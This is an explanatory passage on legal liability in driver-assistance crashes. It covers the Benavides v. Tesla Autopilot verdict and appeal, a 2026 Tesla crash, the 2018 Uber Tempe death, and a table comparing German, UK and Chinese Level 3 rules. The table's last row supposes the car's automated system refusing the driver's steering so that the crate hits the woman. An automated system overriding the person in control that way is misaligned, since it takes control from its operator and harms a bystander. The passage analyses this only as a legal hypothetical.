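According to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*, Tesla argued at trial that no technology on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argued that McGee was fully at fault because he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

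The case against Tesla concerned decisions that it had made years earlier. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two alleged design defects that the judge let the jury consider. The first was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, including this two-lane road with crossing traffic. The second was that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers were watching the road. In three months, including the fatal trip, Autopilot had been disabled 23 times because McGee was inattentive. He often got round these "strikeouts" by stopping, shifting into park and setting off again.

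The plaintiffs' own expert conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. But the judge thought a jury could reasonably find that McGee would have been more attentive if Autopilot had been unavailable there. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs could succeed by showing that a reasonable customer would have expected the car to warn or brake, without proving that a better design existed. According to Reuters (Stempel, 2025), the judge wrote that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

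In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible, leaving the larger share with McGee, who had settled separately. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was roughly $43 million out of about $129 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The judge refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. A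 business coalition filed another the same day, objecting to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

The verdict partly fits the blame experiments, since both the human and the machine failed to react and the jury assigned the human more of the blame. Awad and colleagues had feared that juries would let the maker off, but this jury held it partly responsible. The jury heard weeks of evidence about design and marketing, while participants in the experiments read a few sentences. One verdict, still under appeal, is also weak evidence for how future juries will decide.

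A crash in 2026 may show how much the accelerator matters. A Tesla left a residential street at high speed and killed Martha Avila inside her house. A Tesla vice-president wrote that the driver had pressed the pedal "all the way to 100%" and that the car was going 73 mph (117 km/h). Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) notes that, as in Benavides, the car drove off the road into a large, plainly visible object.

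If Tesla's account is right, the resemblance to McGee's case is limited. McGee's light pressure on the pedal raised the speed but left the car steering, so his override was partial and he may have misunderstood what remained switched on. A driver who floors the pedal has taken over the speed completely. The question about the maker would then be why the car obeyed, since pedal-error devices were designed to keep a car from accelerating when the driver presses the pedal by mistake. Police and federal investigators had opened inquiries when the law school published its post in June.

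### Whether responsibility follows control

Responsibility follows control only loosely, partly because "control" can mean pressing the brake or deciding how the brakes will behave. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the test driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

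The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. The term only partly fits the Tempe case, because the test driver's job was to watch the road and looking up might have saved Herzberg. It fits better where the law leaves a duty with someone who has no real chance of carrying it out.

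The rules for Level 3 cars are meant to avoid that, and they lead to different results in the motorway case. The table covers the case where the woman is hurt.

| What happens in the last two seconds | Germany | United Kingdom | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes, knocks the crate into her, and the driver does nothing | Keeper liable; driver liable unless they prove they were not at fault | Insurer pays; the user is immune from driving offences | Maker or importer answers for any traffic violation |
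| The driver steers, and the car follows | Keeper liable; driver will find it harder to disprove fault | Insurer pays; the driver may have committed an offence | Driver answers if the system was off; if it was on, the maker must prove it played no part |
| The driver steers, the car refuses, and the crate hits her | Keeper liable; driver can point to the log of the refusal | Insurer pays; the immunity presumably continues | Maker or importer answers for any traffic violation |

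In the first two rows, responsibility follows control reasonably well. In the last row, the driver tried to act but the maker's software decided the outcome, and none of these laws has a specific rule for that situation. In Germany the driver would still be presumed at fault at first, and would need the log to show that the car had not responded to the steering wheel.
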